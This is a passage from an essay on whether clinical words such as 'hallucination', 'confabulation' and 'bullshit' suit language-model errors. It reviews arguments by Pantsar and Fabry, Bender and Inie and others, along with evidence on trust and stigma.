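Penalizing errors in scoring should reduce some kinds of error more than others, because a penalty helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, token probability detected unassociated errors well, but was no better than guessing at separating associated errors from correct answers. No threshold on token probability would stop the model from saying Obama was born in Chicago without also making it decline many questions it gets right. Training with penalties might make the model's confidence a better guide to whether it is right, as well as making it more willing to decline, so the prediction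 still needs a test. If associated errors proved much harder to remove, that would be further evidence that the two kinds differ, even if the same incentive encourages both.

### Comparing the faults with clinical categories

The best-supported division inside models is between errors about unfamiliar subjects and errors that follow a strong association. There is also reasonable evidence for separating facts a model can't produce from facts it has but fails to use. These divisions overlap but differ, because a strong association can mislead a model whether or not it has stored the right answer. Researchers have traced failures to use a supplied document, and the words Whisper adds to silence, to other components, but they studied different models.

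None of the clinical terms fits just one of these groups. An invented birthplace for Brenda Johnston is a confabulation as de Boer and colleagues use the word, a plausible answer in place of missing information. But most people who use the word would also apply it to the paper Haiku credited to Karpathy, where the immediate fault was treating a familiar name as a known answer. Placing Obama's birth in Chicago is more like the Moses illusion, in which a closely related name passes a rough check. Xu and colleagues might call the same answer a delusion, because the model tends to be confident in associated errors. Cheang and colleagues didn't test whether such errors persist despite contrary evidence, as clinical delusions do.

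The Karpathy error is the closest match to a clinical mechanism, Schnider's account of spontaneous confabulation. In Schnider's picture test, confabulating patients wrongly accepted pictures that were familiar from an earlier run, and Haiku similarly answered because a name was familiar. But the patients have a real memory of the picture and are wrong about when they saw it, while Haiku had no memory of Karpathy writing that paper. Schnider also attributes confabulation to too little suppression, whereas Haiku invents an answer when a familiar name too easily suppresses its default of declining to answer.

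## The dispute over borrowing clinical words

Critics of the clinical words usually argue that a program can't perceive anything, that talk of hallucinating machines demeans people who hear voices, or that describing software in mental terms makes users trust it too much. The words also match the faults inside models poorly, but critics raise this less often.

### Doctors look for a better word

In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and the humanities computing researcher Kristoffer Nielbo argued in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that "hallucination" is imprecise and may stigmatise patients. According to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they preferred more specific labels, such as "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization", which they hoped would help people understand what produces the errors. "Hasty generalization" could do this for some errors,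 since it fairly describes the confident mistakes that Xu and colleagues linked to similar questions in the training data. But a non sequitur is a conclusion that doesn't follow from what came before, so the term doesn't fit a model that just answers "Sydney" without giving an argument.

The psychiatrist Joseph Thornton proposed "confabulation" in a letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine* that August. In the passages quoted by the medical imaging site AuntMinnie, Thornton says the word fits clinical usage and avoids stigma, and gives citing nonexistent references as an example. Teva Brender, the physician whose article had prompted the letter, agreed to abandon "hallucination" but had doubts about "confabulation" because its definition rules out an intention to deceive, and Brender thought any mention of intention makes a program sound alive.

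Strictly, this doesn't follow. We can say that a falling roof tile has no intention of hurting anyone without suggesting that roof tiles have intentions. Brender may still be right about how readers understand the word, since people rarely deny an intention unless somebody might have had one.

Thornton gave up the term "confabulation" within weeks. In *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) replaced it with "AI misinformation", which ordinary readers understand and which doesn't suggest a mind. The new term is also much vaguer. They quote a definition from ChatGPT under which misinformation may be intentional or unintentional, so the term could cover a lie that someone spreads on purpose. It also loses the distinction that de Boer and colleagues draw between a model that lacks a fact and one that has learned a falsehood.

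An essay on the physicians' site KevinMD (2025) supports another replacement, "fabrications", on the grounds that "hallucinations" trivialises what psychiatric patients experience. But fabrication is usually deliberate. The essay also asks how anyone can hold an algorithm accountable "when it deceives", which again implies an intention to deceive that "confabulation" excludes.

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) make the fullest case for "confabulation" in *Hallucination or Confabulation*. They argue that "hallucination" implies conscious awareness of a sensory input, while "confabulation" describes a mistaken reconstruction shaped by existing knowledge and context, which is closer to how a model builds an answer. They concede that "confabulation" is less widely known and less evocative.

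Smith and colleagues also want the word "confabulation" to suggest ways of improving models. They write that confabulation often follows damage to the right half of the brain, which leaves the left half to work in a literal, overconfident way. They compare a language model to this unchecked left half, and a human supervisor to the missing right half. They expect engineers to connect several specialised models in a similar arrangement.

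The analogy adds little, because a hospital can decide that a doctor should check a program's output without a theory of the hemispheres. The design drawn from the analogy also depends on which theory of confabulation an engineer starts from. An engineer who began with Schnider's reality filtering might build a filter for outdated information instead.

Whisper invented words even with the temperature set to zero, which weakens Smith and colleagues' claim that the randomness in a model's output probably accounts for its false details.

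In *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the journal *NEJM AI*, Vannacci (2026) also prefers "confabulation", because "hallucination" implies an error of perception. Vannacci divides confabulation into ordinary and delusional kinds, with clinical settings in mind. If the delusional kind consists of errors that persist after correction, the division could help doctors recognize when arguing with the program is pointless. But measuring that persistence would require contradicting the model. Xu and colleagues' results with retrieval suggest that high confidence would be a poor substitute for this test.

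### Indifference to the truth

One alternative from outside medicine is "bullshit". In an essay on the subject, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who cares about the truth enough to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether a statement is true or false. Bergstrom and Ogbunu applied this distinction to chatbots in *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (Undark, 2023), although they thought "confabulation" was the best of the psychiatric terms.

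Hicks and colleagues developed the idea in 2024. They call bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead people about the speaker's aims, and "soft" if the speaker has no such intention. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and that it may also produce the hard kind, since its design leads readers to think that the text comes from something with beliefs.

The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject both versions in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*. They argue that even soft bullshit requires a speaker with an agenda, which a chatbot lacks. This seems too strict, because the definition only requires that a certain intention be absent. Their reply on hard bullshit is better. They argue that a program doesn't have intentions just because people may find it natural to describe it that way, and that if the design does deceive users, the developers are the deceivers.

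A more basic problem with "bullshit" as a way to sort errors is that it also covers correct answers. A model asked for the capital of Australia goes through the same process whether it answers "Canberra" or "Sydney", so if indifference to truth makes "Sydney" bullshit, it makes "Canberra" bullshit too. Hicks and colleagues could accept this, since users may need a warning about everything a chatbot writes. But the label doesn't help a developer who is trying to fix the wrong answer.

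The claim that models are indifferent to truth is also open to doubt. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that nothing in the process of generating text checks whether the text is true. That holds for basic token prediction, but developers now also train models on tasks with checkable answers, and Orgad, Ferrando and their colleagues found internal signals that predict whether an answer will be right. A model that has such signals and still answers wrongly is not simply indifferent, though it may be using them poorly.

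*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) summarises a 2025 reply by Gunkel and Coghlan, who point out that "bullshit" describes a program in human terms just as much as the words it is meant to replace. They defend metaphor and think "hallucinate" and "confabulate" are better metaphors than "bullshit".

### Six more terms from psychology

Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, agree that "hallucination" is misleading, but they propose borrowing six other terms from psychology: source amnesia, availability heuristics, recency effect, cognitive dissonance, suggestibility and confabulation. Each term is meant to point to its own remedy.

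Some of the parallels are reasonable. In people, suggestibility means that outside suggestions introduce false details into a memory. Berberette and colleagues apply the term to model answers that adopt a falsehood from the user's prompt. An engineer could test for this by removing the falsehood and asking again.

Other borrowed terms fit much more loosely. When the researchers asked Llama 2 7B to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and then to cite a source, it named and summarised a paper that doesn't exist. The researchers call this source amnesia. A person with source amnesia remembers a fact but not where they learned it, whereas the model may never have stored any link between the fact and a source. The model also gave a source, whereas a forgetful person might have admitted to having none. Thornton used this same error as an example of confabulation.

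The term "recency effect" has changed meaning even more. In people, it means remembering the last items on a list best. Berberette and colleagues apply it to models that learn from ratings to please their users and to favour recent interactions. Their possible example is that GPT-4 correctly identified 17,077 as prime in March 2023 but got it wrong that June. They admit this is speculation, and the example doesn't involve remembering the end of a list.

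Berberette and colleagues define their sixth term, confabulation, so broadly that it undermines the other five. They describe it as a confident but misleading model output, generated with the intention of fulfilling the user's request accurately. Apart from the odd reference to intention, this covers nearly every error in their scheme. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, but two annotators would need rules for choosing between them before the labels could pass the reliability test.

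### Three ways for a metaphor to fail

Pantsar and Fabry think it is a mistake to search for a better metaphor. Their argument relies on conceptual metaphor theory, which George Lakoff and Mark Johnson introduced in 1980. In this theory, a metaphor maps parts of one thing, the source, onto another, the target, so that people who understand the source can better understand the target. For example, someone who says "I'm a little rusty today" is using machines to describe the mind.

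The mapping between machine and mind can be loose. Two parts of a machine might correspond to one part of the mind, and some parts of the mind might correspond to nothing in a machine. But Pantsar and Fabry identify three ways a metaphor can still fail, and they find all three in "hallucination".

| How a metaphor fails | Their example | Their objection to "hallucination" |
|---|---|---|
| The source and target are too different | "Snakes are just big worms" | Hallucinations are conscious experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any |
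| Nobody has a workable mapping | "Mathematics is poetry" | Hallucinations occur in perception, but chatbots produce language |
| The source is unclear | "Life is hell" | Researchers disagree about what hallucinations are |

Psychiatrists disagree about the edges of the concept of hallucination, such as whether a patient must believe that a voice is real. If this lack of clarity ruled out the word for machines, it would also be a reason for doctors to stop using it for patients. People who disagree about what hell is can still understand "life is hell", because they agree that hell is unpleasant. Similarly, when a model transcribes words from silent audio, calling the output a hallucination relies only on the least disputed part of the definition, that nothing was there.

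Pantsar and Fabry consider a related reply, that the metaphor draws on an everyday idea of hallucination rather than a scientific one. They answer that everyday concepts vary between people and cultures too, but they infer this from studies of other concepts, such as pain and lying. This objection is also in tension with their other two, which depend on the concept being clear enough to exclude chatbots by definition.

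The objection about consciousness would count against metaphors that Pantsar and Fabry accept. We can usefully call a person's skills "rusty" even though machines, the source of the metaphor, have no conscious experiences. A metaphor's source and target need to be alike only in the respect that matters. One could define hallucination functionally, as a report that something is present in the input when nothing in the input corresponds to it. This definition covers a patient's report of a voice and Whisper's transcript of rain, without requiring a view about what the patient or Whisper experiences.

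Such a definition leaves out the DSM's requirement that the experience resemble a true perception, and it would count a healthy person who only pretended to hear a voice as hallucinating. A psychiatrist couldn't use it to make a diagnosis, but it might suit an engineer, who has only the recording and the transcript to work from.

The mismatch between perceiving and producing language is the most useful of the three objections, because it applies to some errors and not to others. When a model names Sydney as Australia's capital, it hasn't misperceived or imagined anything in its input, so a word for faulty perception fits poorly. Pantsar and Fabry discuss only text, but they say that their points extend, with adjustments, to models that handle images and sound. This objection doesn't extend easily, because Whisper's output is supposed to report what a recording contains. It makes little difference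 that the report is in words, since doctors also learn about the voices patients hear mostly from what patients say.

Pantsar and Fabry argue that "confabulation" is also an unclear concept. They consider narrowing it to memory, using the philosopher Robins's definition that a person confabulates when they seem to remember an event that has no relation to anything in their past. They conclude that the comparison still fails because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. Studies of patients support this point, since patients mostly confabulate about their own lives.

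However, Robins's definition also fits some of those patients badly. The woman in Schnider's study who packed her suitcase to go and feed her baby had once had a baby to feed. Because her false belief was related to her past, it would seem not to be a confabulation under this definition, although clinicians treat it as a striking example.

Pantsar and Fabry also argue that people confabulate, largely unconsciously, to make sense of themselves and their experiences, and that chatbots don't do this. Their account of human confabulation may be true of healthy people who invent reasons for their choices. But on Schnider's account, spontaneous confabulation occurs when a faulty filter lets an outdated memory through, so the patient need not be trying to make sense of anything. In the abstract of the later version, published in *Synthese*, Pantsar and Fabry name only hallucinating and bullshitting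 as the popular metaphors.

### Words without a mind

Pantsar and Fabry ask what these metaphors offer that "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong" do not. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object even to saying that a system makes mistakes or makes things up. They argue that a word such as "ignore" suggests the system could have paid attention. They also oppose treating the program as the one who acts, because that hides the people who built it or chose to use it. They recommend describing what people use a system to do.

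Bender and Inie borrow a test from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976, McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling the main loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

The test works well on "hallucination" because it exposes the reification that Kendell and Jablensky warned about. If someone says a model cited a nonexistent court case because of G0034, everyone can see that the cause is still unknown.

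But the plain words that Pantsar and Fabry suggest don't mean the same as the word they would replace. BART's expansion of "Mr Juncker" was a hallucination by Cao and colleagues' definition, but it was correct. A model that answers a question about a missing X-ray may also happen to be right. An editor or a doctor would still want to know about such cases. "Unsupported by the article" and "given without an image" describe them accurately and imply nothing about a mind, though they take a few more words.

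Some critics suspect that companies have reasons to avoid plain words. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), argue that terms such as "hallucination" have both a narrow technical meaning and a humanlike everyday one. They say that continuing to use such terms can't be an innocent accident, because ordinary readers will almost certainly take the humanlike meaning. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that "hallucination" helps developers disguise a weakness in their products. They note that OpenAI admits in a footnote to its GPT-4 technical report that "hallucinations" may suggest a humanlike system and mislead people about how the model learns, but still uses the term.

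The footnote shows that OpenAI knew about the problem, but not why it kept the word. Researchers working on translation and summaries had adopted "hallucination" years before ChatGPT existed, so habit is at least as likely an explanation as marketing. The word is also a strange choice for marketing, since it compares the product's output to a symptom.

United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'* argues that the word slows progress towards more reliable systems. Research on Whisper gives some reason to doubt this, because people who called the text it invented "hallucinations" still found likely causes and effective remedies.

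### How researchers use the word

*AI Hallucinations* (Maleki et al., 2024) reviews definitions from many fields, and they conflict even within a field. One law paper uses "hallucination" for the tendency to generate false information, while another limits it to confident responses that the training data don't justify. A robotics paper defines it as unpredictable output, which would exclude predictable errors such as Whisper transcribing background noise as "thank you".

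Several of the definitions include a cause. In one, hallucinations emerge when models produce novel output at the expense of usefulness, and in another they come from errors in converting text into internal representations and back. A definition that includes a cause automatically passes the cause test, because errors with any other cause don't count as hallucinations. It also makes the label hard to assign, since readers of a false answer usually can't tell what caused it.

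Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that humanlike language in general was becoming more common in work on language models. They don't want to ban it, and the 2025 version of their paper credits ideas inspired by human thought, including attention mechanisms, with significant advances. It also says that calling an error a hallucination subtly influences where people think the error came from. This is plausible, but counting words in articles can't establish it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the wider debate, adds that the proposed alternatives to "hallucination" also rely on metaphors.

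### Trust in the program

Bender and Inie say that humanlike language promotes misplaced trust. They had already helped test a version of this claim in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 954 people recruited online read short descriptions of fictional products in pairs, such as two personal assistants or two health apps. One description in each pair, chosen at random, used humanlike language and the other avoided it. Participants had to say which product they would trust more for their own use, which would give its users better output, or both.

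| Question | Chose humanlike description | Chose plain description | Share choosing humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you trust? | 2,544 | 2,441 | 51.0% |
| Which would give better output? | 2,529 | 2,439 | 50.9% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. If we treat the choices as independent, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the humanlike descriptions can't have had a large effect on average.

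With the two rounds of the study combined, participants slightly preferred products described with words for thinking, such as "know" or "decide", but this preference may depend more on the products than on the words. Nearly all of it came from the first round, where 56.5% chose products described this way for their own use, compared with 49.8% in the second. The researchers used these words for different products in the second round. Recommendation systems and personal assistants, which had been described with these words in the first round, again did better with humanlike descriptions, although the descriptions now presented them as agents.

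The study is also a limited test of trust. Participants had to choose one product from each pair, and many explained that they distrusted both and picked the one that could do less harm. The study could have missed an effect on how much people rely on a program they already use.

It provides even less evidence about "hallucination", because none of the descriptions concerned errors. The word could raise trust if readers take a hallucination for a rare lapse in a system that normally perceives things correctly, but it might lower trust if they find it more alarming than a wrong answer. Labels can change people's impressions of software. Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models".

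Any experiment on how the word "hallucination" affects trust would have to separate the effect of the word from the effect of the error. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants said their experience of false answers had greatly reduced their trust, 20% reported a small drop and 49% reported no change. Some of those who lost the most trust hadn't known about such errors, and probably lost it during the survey, when they saw an example. They were presumably reacting to the false answer rather than to the survey's term for it.

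### Attitudes to patients

The argument about stigma has even less evidence behind it. Hatem and colleagues say that "AI hallucination" stigmatises both AI systems and people who hallucinate, but they cite no measurements of anyone's attitudes. The worry makes more sense for patients than for AI systems, since it is hard to see what stigma would mean for an AI system. Someone who mostly meets the word in stories about invented court cases might come to think that people who hear voices also make things up. But everyday use of the word about software may also make it less frightening. Pantsar and Fabry point out that hallucinations are common outside psychiatric illness, for example after a bereavement, so many people who have them might not recognise themselves in the stereotype.

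If the worry is justified, "confabulation" isn't a safe replacement, because it would transfer the same association to people with dementia, brain injuries or Korsakov's syndrome. The effect might be smaller at first because fewer people know the word, but that advantage would disappear if the campaign to popularise it succeeded. Vannacci's "delusional confabulation" would extend the association to two groups of patients.

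One experiment could address both trust and stigma. Researchers could give several groups of readers the same news story about a chatbot's false answer, calling it a hallucination in one version, a confabulation in another and a wrong answer in a third. They could then ask the readers how much they would rely on the chatbot, and whether they would believe what a colleague who hears voices told them about something ordinary, such as when a meeting ended.
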